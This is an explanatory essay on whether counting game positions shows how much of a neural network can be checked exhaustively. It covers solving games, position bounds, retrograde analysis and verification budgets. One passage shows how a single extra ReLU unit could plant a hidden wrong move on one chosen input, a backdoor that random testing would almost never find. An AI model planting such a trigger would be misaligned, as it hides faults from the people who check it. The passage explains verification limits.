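# Does counting the positions of small board games show how much of an AI system could be checked exhaustively?

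## Solving a game and verifying a neural network

Solving a board game means working out, by proof or by computation, how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. Researchers have solved tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and several other two-player games. They often judge whether solving a game is feasible by estimating how many positions it has. Verifying a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a set of stored numbers, usually fitted to data) means proving that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in some set.

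Solving a game and verifying a neural network have the same logical form, since both require showing that the answer is right in every case. In both, the work seems to grow with the number of cases. A computer can check the few thousand positions of tic-tac-toe in a moment. For chess, *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) uses a figure of 10^47 positions and calculates that a machine spending one nanosecond on each would need 10^38 seconds, about 10^20 times the age of the universe. A count of a network's possible inputs may not mark the same kind of boundary between what people could check case by case and what they never could, because "case", "every" and "right" do not mean quite the same thing in the two fields.

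### Positions, and three senses of "solved"

A position is the arrangement of the board plus anything else that affects future play, such as whose turn it is. In tic-tac-toe, the marks on the board are enough to work out whose turn it is. Cross moves first, so it is cross's turn when there are equal numbers of crosses and noughts. A game's state space is the set of all positions that can arise in it, and its state-space complexity is the size of that set.

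Each of the nine squares can be empty, hold a cross or hold a nought, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the board. This is an upper bound, meaning the true count can't be larger, because it includes boards that no game can produce, such as one with five crosses and no noughts or one with a completed row for each player. Removing the impossible boards leaves 5,478 legal positions, according to Plaat. Treating rotations and reflections of a board as the same position reduces the count to 765.

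The state space differs from the game tree, which contains every possible course of play. Suppose cross has two opposite corners and nought has the centre. Cross could have taken the corners in either order, so this position appears twice in the tree but only once in the state space. With nine possible first moves, eight replies and so on, tic-tac-toe has at most 9! = 362,880 sequences of moves. Many games finish early, and the exact number is 255,168. A program that stores its result for each position needs to analyse that position only once, so the state space is a more natural comparison for a network's inputs than the tree.

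What counts as the right answer at a position has an exact definition. Give a position the value +1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. The rules fix the value of every finished game, and each earlier position takes the best value that its player can reach (working backwards like this is called retrograde analysis). Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, states the condition for a correct move as

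−v(T(s, a)) = v(s),

where s is the position, a is the move, T(s, a) is the position that results and v is the value for whoever is about to play. The minus sign is there because the turn has passed to the opponent, whose gain is the first player's loss. A correct move, in other words, gives nothing away.

People who call a game "solved" may mean any of three things, which Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, separated:

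- A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when the value of its starting position is known, even if nobody can say how to play.
- It is *weakly solved* when a strategy is known that secures the right result from the starting position, though not from every other position.
- It is *strongly solved* when the right result and a best move are known for every legal position.

Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board, can be solved in the ultra-weak sense without examining any positions. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra move never hurts the player who has it, so the first player can force a win on a board of any size. Allis remarks that this argument is of little use to a player choosing a move.

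Weak and strong solutions of tic-tac-toe can differ after a player makes a mistake. The game is a draw with best play. If cross opens in a corner and nought replies on an edge, cross can force a win, but a player with only a weak solution may miss it and draw. A strong solution must include a winning reply, and it must also cover positions that a sensible player would never reach. A strong solution always contains a weak one, and a weak solution settles the value of the starting position, so the three senses of solving a game form an order. Only a strong solution covers every position, so it is the closest of the three to checking a network on every input.

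Allis required the strategy for a weakly or strongly solved game to run on reasonable resources, which Allis took to mean roughly a state-of-the-art computer and a few minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, since searching the entire tree would be a valid strategy. Networks need a similar condition to determine which sets of inputs can be checked in practice, because any finite set can be checked in principle.

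### What a verifier proves about a network

A neural network, once its designers have finished adjusting it, is a fixed function: the same list of numbers in always produces the same list of numbers out. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives about the smallest possible example,

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

The network multiplies its input by a weight, here 2, and adds a constant, here 1. The result goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives −3, which the ReLU changes to 0. Larger networks have many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a network that sorts images into categories, each final output is a score for one category, and the label is the category with the highest score.

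The input space is the set of all inputs a network could be given. Its size depends on which inputs count, just as tic-tac-toe has 19,683 boards or 5,478 depending on whether unreachable ones are included. One of the networks that Garrido Merchán studied plays the chess endgame of king and rook against a lone king. Its input is a row of 192 0s and 1s, 64 for each of the three pieces, with a single 1 marking each piece's square. If any pattern of 0s and 1s is allowed, there are 2^192 possible inputs, or about 6 × 10^57. Requiring exactly one square per piece cuts this to 64^3 = 262,144, of which 175,168 are legal chess positions with the network to move. The network's arithmetic would also work on fractions, and if those are allowed, the number of possible inputs is infinite.

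A property is a precise statement that a network's output must satisfy for every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi writes properties in two parts, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1. The input condition could allow every picture in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its original value, and the output condition could require the label to stay the same. An input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property.

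Verifying a neural network is usually a more modest goal than solving a game. The rules of tic-tac-toe determine the value of every position, so one can state exactly what it means to play correctly everywhere. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness does not alter the label. A network can satisfy such a property for every input in the stated set and still mislabel all of them.

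An exhaustive check can establish a property of a network by running it on every input in a finite set and comparing each output with the required one. Garrido Merchán did this for a ReLU network that plays tic-tac-toe. The game has 5,478 legal positions, of which 958 are finished games, leaving 4,520 to check. From each of these, the check followed the network's play against every legal sequence of replies and compared the outcome with the value given by an oracle, an independent source of correct answers. The oracle was a separately written program that shared no code with the network. The network achieved the correct value every time.

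That result, a network checked at every position of a strongly solved game, is the closest the two fields come to meeting. Unusually, the network's weights come from reasoning about the rules, with no training on data. But running a network on 4,520 inputs takes the same work wherever its weights came from.

A set-based check proves a property for many positions or inputs at once, without visiting each one. For example, the output of the earlier function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 when x lies between 0 and 1. An exhaustive check of this property could never finish, because there are infinitely many such x. But doubling a number between 0 and 1 gives a number between 0 and 2, adding 1 gives a number between 1 and 3, and the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. These three steps prove the property for every x in the range. The hex argument is also set-based, and so, in a small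 way, is the reduction of tic-tac-toe to 765 positions, where the answer for one board also holds for up to seven others.

### Testing and verifying

Testing establishes that the output was right for the inputs somebody tried. Verifying establishes that it is right for all inputs in the stated set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the verifier's claim as

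for all x in X, ψ(f(x)),

where X is the set of inputs, f the network and ψ the requirement on its output. In practice, they explain, verifiers attack the problem from the other side and search for an x in X that violates ψ. If they can prove that no such x exists, the property holds.

The toy network can pass several tests of a property that is false. Suppose we tighten the requirement so that the output must not exceed 2.9. The inputs x = 0, 0.5 and 0.9 give outputs of 1, 2 and 2.8, so all three tests pass, but x = 1 gives 3, which violates the requirement. One failed test disproves a property, but passed tests prove it only if they cover the whole input set, which makes them an exhaustive check.

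Connect Four provides a less artificial case. On a reduced board of four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins, Garrido Merchán checked a network at all 104,399 unfinished positions, and it achieved the correct value from each. The standard board has on the order of 10^13 reachable positions, too many for the study to enumerate, so Garrido Merchán tested a second, simpler network there on sampled games. Against an opponent choosing moves at random, this network won 99.8 per cent of games when it moved first and 99.5 per cent when it moved second. Against a program that searched four moves ahead (counting both players' moves), it lost all 800 games. Each result reflects the positions that one kind of opponent tends to bring about, so the games against the random opponent alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of how the network plays.

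### Parameters are not inputs

People generally describe the size of a network by its number of parameters, meaning the weights and added constants stored inside it. This is a different quantity from the number of inputs the network could receive, and only the number of inputs corresponds to the number of positions in a game. The networks that Garrido Merchán checked exhaustively make the separation visible:

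| Game | Unfinished positions | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to seven | 511 | 4,323 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 boxes | 4,095 | 16,924 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 15,781 |
| Othello, 4×4 board | 53,651 | 139,361 |
| Connect Four, 4×5 board | 104,399 | 62,363 |

Adding parameters to a network does not add cases to check. The Othello network has more than twice as many parameters as the Connect Four network but about half as many positions to check. In Nim, where players take objects from piles, a short arithmetic rule picks the winning move, and the size of the network depends on the 24 moves it has to score, however many positions there are. The toy network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) has two parameters and infinitely many inputs. However, more parameters make each run of a network slower and can make a set-based proof much harder to find.

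There are three views of what a count of cases shows about a network. The first is that checking a network case by case becomes impractical at roughly the same count as it does for a game. The second is that the count misleads, because feasibility depends on whether some method can settle many cases together. Heule and Rothkrantz make this argument about games in *Solving games*. The third is that people should count something less numerous than inputs, such as a network's activation patterns, which are records of which ReLU units are on or off.

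The disagreement is partly about whether continuously varying inputs differ in kind from board positions. It is also about whether behaviour like a language model's has a fixed list of cases to check, or agreed right answers to check them against.

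## How positions are counted to judge whether a game can be solved

Researchers usually begin judging whether a computer could solve a game by calculating an upper bound on the number of positions. As with tic-tac-toe, they start from a simple count and remove impossible boards, because listing the positions one by one would be a good part of the work they are trying to estimate. If the upper bound is small enough for a computer to work through that many positions, a strong solution is feasible.

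### An upper bound for Tablut

Tablut is a Nordic board game that Carl Linnaeus described in the eighteenth century after watching Sámi people play it. The board has 81 squares. White has a king and eight soldiers, and wins by getting the king to one of 16 escape squares on the edge of the board. Black has 16 soldiers and wins by surrounding the king. Only the king may stand on the central square, the castle, and only Black's soldiers may stand on the 16 camp squares, where they begin the game.

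Galassi (2021), in *An Upper Bound on the Complexity of Tablut*, started by letting every square vary independently. The castle is empty or holds the king (2 options), and each camp square is empty or holds a black soldier (2). Each of the other 20 edge squares is empty or holds a soldier of either colour (3), and each of the remaining 44 squares could also hold the king (4). Multiplying these gives

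2 × 2^16 × 3^20 × 4^44 ≈ 10^41.

Nearly all of these boards are impossible. Each of the 44 squares can hold a king regardless of what is on the others, so the total includes boards with dozens of kings, boards with no king and boards with eighty black soldiers.

The next calculation allowed only the pieces that an unfinished game can contain, which are one king, between 1 and 16 black soldiers and at most 8 white ones. With the king in the castle, 80 squares remain, and the number of ways to place b black and w white soldiers on them is

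80! / (b! × w! × (80 − b − w)!).

Dividing by b! and w! removes the duplicates from swapping identical soldiers. Adding up the results for every permitted b and w, and doing the same with the king on each of the 44 other squares, gives a total of 6.1 × 10^27. Fixing the number of pieces shrinks the bound by a factor of more than ten trillion.

That total still includes boards with white soldiers in the camps. Galassi counted the camp squares separately, so that only black soldiers could occupy them, which reduced the total to 9.5 × 10^26. Galassi then added back the finished positions, in which either the king has escaped (2.3 × 10^26 boards) or Black has captured it in the castle, beside the castle, beside a camp or in the open. Each type of capture has its own formula because a different number of black soldiers must surround the king. The finished positions come to 4.6 × 10^26, and the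 whole state space to at most 1.4 × 10^27.

Such a count can include impossible arrangements and still be an upper bound, though a looser one, but it must not leave out any possible ones. Galassi noticed, for instance, that if black soldiers still fill the three ends of a T-shaped camp, the fourth soldier must still be boxed in between them, but did not use this to lower the total. The count also does not include whose turn it is, or merge rotations and reflections of the same board. Including the turn would double the total, and merging the boards could divide it by nearly eight.

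Brandubh is an Irish relative of Tablut, played with 13 pieces on a smaller, 7 × 7 board. In *An Upper Bound on the State-Space Complexity of Brandubh*, Compy, Evey and colleagues (2020) put the number of states at about 10^14, more than Connect Four but fewer than draughts. They chose the game partly because its complexity, well below that of chess, "should make it tractable for strong solving".

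### Retrograde analysis

To judge from the number of positions whether a game can be solved, we need to know how much work each position requires. This is simple to estimate for retrograde analysis because it handles every position in much the same way.

In one simple game, two players alternately remove one or two counters from a pile, and a player who cannot move loses. A pile of 0 is therefore lost for the player to move. Piles of 1 and 2 are won, because the player can take everything and leave 0. From a pile of 3, both moves leave the opponent with a won pile, so 3 is lost. By the same reasoning, 4 and 5 are won and 6 is lost. Each answer depends only on earlier answers, so nobody has to play through complete games.

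Board games are harder because play can go round in circles. Elderbroek (2025), in *Constructing a forward-looking adaptation of retrograde analysis through the lens of Onitama*, sets out a version that copes with this. In outline, the computer does the following:

1. Label every final position that has a winner as won or lost for the player whose turn it would be.
2. Take a labelled position and find the positions from which a player could have moved into it.
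3. If the labelled position is lost for the player about to move there, label the earlier position won, since its player can hand the opponent a lost game.
4. If the labelled position is won for the player about to move there, cross off the move that leads to it. Once every move from the earlier position is crossed off, label that position lost.
5. When no new labels appear, label everything left over a draw.

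The last step works because a leftover position has no move into a lost one, or it would be won, and has at least one move that is not crossed off, or it would be lost. A player in a leftover position can therefore always move to another leftover position or into a finished draw, and never has to lose.

The computer deals with each move between two positions once, so the running time is proportional to the number of moves. That number is the number of positions times the average number of moves available in each, and the average changes slowly. In Elderbroek's tests on small versions of the board game Onitama, going from a 3 × 3 board to one with an extra row multiplied the positions by seven, from 59,666 to 431,793, while the average number of moves rose only from 2.8 to 3.6. Memory grows in proportion too, because the computer keeps one entry for each position. Two bits are enough for an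 entry, since there are four possibilities: won, lost, drawn or not yet known. (Storing how many moves remain to be crossed off takes extra room while the program runs.)

Programmers often use retrograde analysis to build databases of endgames, which Plaat says Bellman and Thompson were among the first to propose. The chess computer Deep Blue had a database covering endings with five pieces and some with six. Researchers have also used retrograde analysis to solve whole games, including nine men's morris and awari.

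For some games, a computer can work through the positions in a single sweep. In Konane, or Hawaiian checkers, every move after the opening removes at least one stone by jumping over it, so it leads to a position with fewer stones. Siefke (2025), in *Solving Konane Using Proof-Number Search and Extensions*, could therefore settle all positions with one stone, then all with two, and so on. Many arrangements of stones cannot occur in play, so the program first searched forward from the start to find the reachable positions. On a 6 × 6 board there were 3.7 × 10^9 of them, after merging symmetrical boards. Finding them took 428 seconds, and working out their values took another 628.

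### From a count to a budget

Because time and memory both grow in proportion to the number of positions, a count converts directly into a budget. For N positions, at two bits each and 10^9 positions a second, a computer needs

N / 4 bytes of storage and N / 10^9 seconds.

At an assumed speed of one nanosecond per position, which Plaat also used for chess, Brandubh's 10^14 states would take about 28 hours and need 25 terabytes of storage. Tablut's 1.4 × 10^27 states would take about 44 billion years.

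Some solved games show how realistic such budgets are. *Pentago is a First Player Win* (Irving, 2014) reports a strong solution of pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate quarters of the board. Pentago has 3.0 × 10^15 states, thirty times the bound for Brandubh, and a supercomputer running 98,304 threads (parallel streams of work) solved it in four hours. *Strongly Solving 2048₄ₓ₃* (Kaneko and Yamashita, 2025) describes how a personal computer took a few days to solve a reduced version of the sliding-tile game 2048, which has 1,152,817,492,752 states.

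| Game | Positions | Time at 10^9 a second | Storage at 2 bits each | Time actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konane, 6×6 | 3.7 × 10^9 | 4 seconds | 0.9 gigabytes | 18 minutes |
| 2048, 4×3 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 19 minutes | 290 gigabytes | A few days |
| Brandubh | 10^14 (upper bound) | 28 hours | 25 terabytes | No known solution |
| Pentago | 3.0 × 10^15 | 35 days | 750 terabytes | 4 hours |
| Tablut | 1.4 × 10^27 (upper bound) | 44 billion years | 3.5 × 10^14 terabytes | No known solution |

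The assumed speed is far too high for one ordinary machine and too low for a supercomputer. Siefke's server processed about 3.5 million Konane positions a second, including the time spent finding them. Irving's figures for pentago work out at about 200 billion a second, or 2 million for each thread. But the conclusions about Brandubh and Tablut are the same at either speed. Brandubh would take about eleven months at the Konane rate and eight minutes at the pentago rate, while Tablut would take some 200 million years even at the faster rate.

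Storage is a stricter limit. Retrograde analysis reads and writes entries scattered across its table, which is slow on disk. Irving kept the whole computation in the supercomputer's memory and judged that a version relying on disks would have been much slower. Kaneko and Yamashita could use a personal computer because the sum of the tiles in 2048 rises by two or four every turn. This let them group the states by sum and hold only a few neighbouring groups in memory, each with fewer than 300 million states. Pieces in Brandubh can move back and forth, so its positions can't be ordered as neatly, although a program could still group them by the pieces left on the board.

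Two bits per position is enough only if the program can calculate where in the table each position belongs. Siefke devised a formula that gives every arrangement of Konane stones its own number, which can serve as its address. Without such a formula, the computer must also store a name for each position. In the game 2048, each name takes 48 bits, and naming the boards that can arise just after a player's move would have filled about 4.4 terabytes. A compact encoding reduced this to about 1.4 terabytes, still several times what two bits per position would need. A formula may also reserve slots for arrangements that never occur, in which case some of the excess in the upper bound takes up storage.

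Nobody appears to have published a solution of Brandubh since Compy and colleagues gave their bound. Pentago, which is thirty times the size, had already been solved, so it is more likely that few people have tried than that Brandubh is too large to solve.

### What a lower bound can show

An upper bound on the number of positions can show that a computation is feasible, because if 10^14 positions fit the budget, so does any smaller number. A huge upper bound doesn't show that it is infeasible, because the true number may be far smaller. Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound on the work, meaning a minimum number of steps the method must take. Retrograde analysis has to label every reachable position, so a lower bound on the number of reachable positions is enough.

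Counting positions is not enough to judge every way of solving a game. A weak solution can ignore many positions, so a game with too many positions for retrograde analysis may still be solvable. The survey *Games solved* (van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck, 2002) concluded that the difficulty of choosing correct moves matters more than the size of the state space.

Elderbroek used upper and lower bounds on the number of positions to argue that retrograde analysis could not feasibly solve Onitama. Each player has a master and four students on a 5 × 5 board, and wins by capturing the opposing master or by moving their own master onto the opposing master's starting square. Five cards, drawn at random from 16, determine how pieces may move. Each player holds two cards and, after using one to move, swaps it for the fifth.

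Elderbroek calculated the upper bound by counting the ways to place one or two masters and up to four students a side on 25 squares, which gives 38,813,144,750 boards. The five cards can be shared out in 30 ways, and either player may move next, so there are at most 60 times as many positions as boards, or about 2.3 × 10^12.

The lower bound comes from describing a family of boards and proving that players can reach all of them. Elderbroek kept the proof manageable by assuming that all five cards are the same and allow a step forward, left or right. One player captures a student. The other then moves a piece back and forth along the home row while the first arranges pieces on the rest of the board. Elderbroek showed that, with enough of these waiting moves, the first player can reach any arrangement in the family. On a 5 × 5 board, this means at least 38,760 boards can be reached, about a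 millionth of the upper bound.

A computer could label 38,760 positions in a moment, so this lower bound does not rule out retrograde analysis on the standard board. A board with n columns and m rows has at least (m − 2)^(n − 1) reachable arrangements, which is only 81 for the standard board. But the count grows exponentially with the number of columns, so it exceeds any fixed computing budget on a sufficiently wide board.

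The case for infeasibility therefore rests mainly on timings. Elderbroek called a solution feasible if it took less than two hours on one desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the largest board that plain retrograde analysis solved within that limit was 3 × 4. These timings depend heavily on the program. Between the 3 × 3 and 3 × 4 boards, the number of positions grew sevenfold but the total time grew 115-fold, from 39 seconds to 75 minutes. The program spent 0.6 seconds of those 75 minutes on retrograde analysis and the rest building its graph of positions and moves. This suggests that inefficient bookkeeping contributed more to the disproportionate growth than the size of the game did.

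At 10^9 positions a second, the upper bound of 2.3 × 10^12 positions would take about 39 minutes to process, and at two bits each the positions would fill 580 gigabytes. That is too much for Elderbroek's desktop but much less than Brandubh would need. A program called *Onitama-tb* has built a table for the full ten-piece game, with about 800 billion entries covering every forced win. Its developer says this took a couple of hours on a computer with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory.

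*Onitama-tb* saves memory by storing boards from only one player's side and omitting positions where the player can win immediately, about 65 per cent of the total. Omitting these positions cut the memory requirement from 240 gigabytes to 96, and compression reduced it to 64. The developer found that most of the remaining positions are close to a forced win, so the first few passes settle the vast majority of them.

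This amounts to a strong solution for one set of cards. Onitama has 2,348 sets when symmetrical ones are merged, and each makes a separate game. At two hours a set, one computer would need about 196 days to solve them all. The developer considers it realistic to generate and store at least the drawn positions for every set in advance, but does not report having done so. Onitama as a whole therefore remains unsolved, though apparently not because it has too many positions.

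### How loose the bounds are

Go is one of the few large games for which researchers know both a simple upper bound and the exact count of legal positions. Each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, which gives an upper bound of 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, arrangements. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones of one colour touches an empty point. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 3^4 = 81 arrangements are legal. The illegal ones are the 16 with no empty point and 8 in which two stones of one colour cut off a stone of the other from the only empty point.

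*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10^170, or 1.2 per cent of the simple bound. It also proves that every legal position can arise in a game if the rules let players remove their own stones by suicide. Using the exact count instead of the bound makes no practical difference to whether anyone could visit every position.

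They could count so many positions because they did not have to list them. Their program fills in the board one point at a time and stores only three things about the border of the filled part: the colours there, which groups still need an empty point, and which of those groups are connected. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so the program merges them and keeps a running total. For the 19 × 19 board, it needs to distinguish at most about 3.6 × 10^11 kinds of border. This method gives the number of legal positions, but not who wins from any of them.

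Sampling can give a good estimate with much less effort. In an online discussion that began in 1992, Achim Flammenkamp used simulation to estimate that 1.2 per cent of Go arrangements were legal, and the exact count confirmed this more than twenty years later. Sampling works well for Go because a computer can easily check whether an arrangement is legal. It is harder when there is no quick way to test whether players could have reached a position.

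Onitama's upper bound is even tighter on the larger boards that Elderbroek could enumerate. On the 3 × 4 board with identical cards, the upper bound is 730,008 positions, of which 431,793 are reachable, while the lower bound is only 111. If the pattern continues, the true count for the standard board is much closer to its upper bound, which is in the trillions, than to its lower bound, which is in the tens of thousands.

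Bounds for other games can be much looser. For chess, Galassi lists upper bounds of both 10^43 and 10^50, so the larger must be at least ten million times too high. For Tablut, Galassi gives an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^27 but no lower bound, and warns that the true number may be much smaller. A computer working at the pentago rate could label about 6.6 × 10^18 positions in a year. Tablut would fit within that year only if no more than about one in 200 million of the positions in the bound were real. Nobody has ruled this out, but the overcount would be far greater than in Go or Onitama. Galassi expected even a weak solution to be difficult, because games with similar counts were still unsolved. One of them was Othello, which Takizawa weakly solved in 2023, as Kaneko and Yamashita note.

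## The view that counting sets the same limit for networks

The true number of positions in a game may be manageable even if the upper bound is huge, whereas a network's inputs can often be counted exactly. If a network accepts any greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels, every such picture counts as an input, and running the network on all of them takes at least one run per picture. On this view, case-by-case checking reaches the same limit for networks as for games, when there are more cases than steps that computers can take. Nobody appears to have published the full comparison, but computer scientists have used its central argument since about 1970.

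### Why a black-box checker must try every input

A black-box checker can give a network inputs and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights. Suppose the checker has tried all but one of the possible inputs and found every output correct. A network that is right everywhere would give these results, but so would one that is wrong only on the remaining input, so the checker has to run that input to tell them apart. Choosing the order of the inputs cleverly does not help, because some input always remains untried until the last run.

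One might reply that a network is not an arbitrary function, and that a network with a single wrong answer among 10^50 inputs would have to be enormous or could not exist. In fact, one extra ReLU is enough. Garrido Merchán describes a unit that responds to exactly one pattern of 0s and 1s. If the pattern s has n entries, of which z are 0, the unit computes

ReLU(x · (2s − 1) + z − (n − 1)),

where x · (2s − 1) means adding up the entries of x in the places where s has a 1 and subtracting those where s has a 0. For the pattern 101, this works out as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). The input 101 gives 1, and the other seven inputs give 0.

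Someone could attach such a unit to the king-and-rook network, which accepts 2^192 patterns of 0s and 1s. With a large enough weight on its output, the unit would force a bad move on one chosen pattern and leave the network's play unchanged on all the others. The unit would add a few hundred numbers to a network that already has more than two million.

Random tests can still show how common errors are. If a network is wrong on one input in a million, three million random inputs have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. But if it is wrong on only one of 2^192 possible inputs, that chance is about 5 × 10^−52.

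### From a multiplier to neural networks

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made this argument about a piece of hardware. A computer at Dijkstra's university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, so there were 2^54 pairs to try, or about 1.8 × 10^16. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. (In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra assumed 2^14 multiplications a second, which gives 30,000 years.)

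The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications before it wore out. Dijkstra argued that an error in any of them could still matter, because nobody knows in advance which ones the machine will have to do. A programmer who writes "the product" relies on every product being right. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases, so programmers can use tests to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

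Computers can now check every case in the example. At 10^9 multiplications a second, all 2^54 would take about 208 days, and at the speed of the supercomputer that solved pentago, 25 hours. But processors now commonly multiply 64-bit numbers. There are 2^128 pairs of these, and even the supercomputer would need about 5 × 10^19 years to check them all. Faster hardware increases the number of cases that can be checked, but a few dozen more bits of input are enough to make a task too large again.

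Knuth (1976), in *Mathematics and Computer Science*, explained why some finite numbers might as well be infinite. Knuth imagined filling a cube 40 billion light years on each side, larger than the then-known universe, with cubes smaller than a proton. It would hold fewer than 10^125 of them. Knuth concluded that whether a number is finite matters less than whether it is realistic.

Researchers in network verification rely on the same distinction. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call the input space "effectively infinite" and conclude that checking every input is not feasible. A digital picture has finitely many possible versions, but the count would be infinite if brightness were treated as a real number. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call ordinary testing fundamentally insufficient for uses such as avionics and medical diagnosis because each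 test covers a single input. Both papers then turn to methods that prove a property for a whole set of inputs, so neither treats the number of possible inputs as a limit on verification in general.

### How far an exhaustive check could reach

The computation needed to check every input is the number of inputs multiplied by the operations in each run. In a simple network, a run takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a checker can perform 10^26 operations, which would take about three years on a machine that performs 10^18 a second. A small image network with 100,000 parameters needs 2 × 10^5 operations per run, so the checker could run it 5 × 10^20 times.

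With 256 levels of grey, a picture of 28 × 28 pixels can take

256^784 ≈ 10^1888

forms. If every one of Knuth's 10^125 tiny cubes were a computer with this budget, together they could check about 5 × 10^145 pictures, a negligible fraction of the total.

Most of these pictures look like random noise, and users of the network may not care how it labels them. Leaving them out would be like removing impossible boards from a count of positions. But the rules of tic-tac-toe determine exactly which 5,478 positions are legal, and no such rule identifies the meaningful pictures. Even keeping only one picture in 10^1000 would leave 10^888, still too many to check.

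More modest sets of inputs do fit the budget:

| Set of inputs | Number of inputs | Within 5 × 10^20 runs? |
|---|---|---|
| One 28×28 greyscale picture with up to two pixels changed | 2.0 × 10^10 | Yes |
| All 8×8 black-and-white pictures | 1.8 × 10^19 | Yes |
| One 28×28 greyscale picture with up to four pixels changed | 6.6 × 10^19 | Yes |
| All 3×3 greyscale pictures | 4.7 × 10^21 | No |
| One 28×28 greyscale picture with up to five pixels changed | 2.6 × 10^24 | No |
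| One 28×28 greyscale picture with every pixel changed by at most one level | Up to 10^374 | No |

A black-box checker could therefore prove that a label stays the same under any change to four pixels, but not that it stays the same under invisible changes to every pixel in the image. People who verify networks more often want the second kind of proof.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a model with a billion parameters, which needs about 2 × 10^9 operations per token, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 10^15 prompts of three tokens, and running the model on all of them takes

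10^15 × 3 × 2 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^24 operations,

or 6 per cent of the budget. There are 10^20 prompts of four tokens, which would take 8 × 10^29 operations, 8,000 times the budget. The checker could save some work by processing each shared opening only once, but would still exceed the budget 2,000 times over.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each additional token in a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000. If the available computing power doubled every two years, the length of prompt that could be checked exhaustively would grow by one token about every 33 years. At 25 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, there are 10^125 possible prompts, equal to Knuth's upper limit on the number of tiny cubes. A vocabulary of 64 tokens allows far fewer, with only 16.8 million prompts of length four.

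There are 10^15 three-token prompts, the longest that could feasibly be checked exhaustively. That is about a third of the number of states in pentago, one of the largest solved games. But each prompt takes six billion operations, far more than retrograde analysis spends on a position, so a large network reaches the limit at a lower count than a game does. Checking every prompt would also give only the model's next token after each one, whereas people use language models for whole replies.

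### Networks checked at every position

The two counts are the same for small games, because a network that plays one takes the game's positions as its inputs. Garrido Merchán used such games to test how well a language model can write a network's weights directly from a game's rules. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 received the rules, the required format and a tic-tac-toe network as a worked example. It could run code and search a game exhaustively, but could not train the network on data.

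Including the tic-tac-toe network, there were ten networks for five pairs of games. The games in each pair were meant to be similarly difficult but otherwise unrelated, so that a quirk of one game would not be mistaken for a general result. The pairs were Nim and Wythoff's game, tic-tac-toe and Dots and Boxes, Connect Four and Othello on small boards, the same two games on standard boards, and two chess endgames.

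Most of the networks rank moves by simple rules, such as completing a line before blocking the opponent's. A network can store exceptions for positions where these rules give the wrong move. The tic-tac-toe network needs 80 exceptions and the small Connect Four network needs 751. With these exceptions included, the six networks for Nim, Wythoff's game, tic-tac-toe, Dots and Boxes and the two small boards play correctly from every reachable position.

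The largest of these checks covered 104,399 unfinished Connect Four positions and took about 100 seconds on a sixteen-core machine. At that rate, checking the 10^13 positions of standard Connect Four would take about 300 years, and the study treats them as intractable. But researchers solved pentago, which has three hundred times as many positions, in an afternoon. Running the standard Connect Four network once on every position would take only about 5 × 10^18 operations. The study's cut-off therefore reflects its own machine and programs, and is far below what others could check.

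A bad estimate of the count can also lead people or models to give up too early. When Garrido Merchán asked other models to build the same networks, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to build the one for the small Connect Four board. It had estimated about 10^8 positions, roughly 500 times the true total of 195,472, and judged the task impractical. At the rate above, checking 10^8 positions would have taken only about a day.

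#### Two chess endgames

In the two chess endgames, a king and rook or a king and queen must checkmate a lone king. Garrido Merchán checked the network's chosen move in every legal position rather than following every line of play. A separate program had already worked out by retrograde analysis how many moves each position was from checkmate. Garrido Merchán also ran 3,000 games in each endgame between the network and an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network.

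| Measure | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions checked | 175,168 | 144,508 |
| Positions where the network chose a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Positions with checkmate available in one move where the network played it | 84.9% | 100% |
| Positions where the network's move brought checkmate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Games that ended in checkmate | 0.57% | 9.13% |

Both networks handle immediate tactics well but fail to carry out a longer plan. The longest wins take sixteen moves with the rook and ten with the queen, and a player who makes progress only occasionally will rarely finish them. The rook network gave its rook away for nothing in 58.5 per cent of games. The queen network never lost its queen, but in 90.87 per cent of games it reached the move limit, which was three times the length of the longest win.

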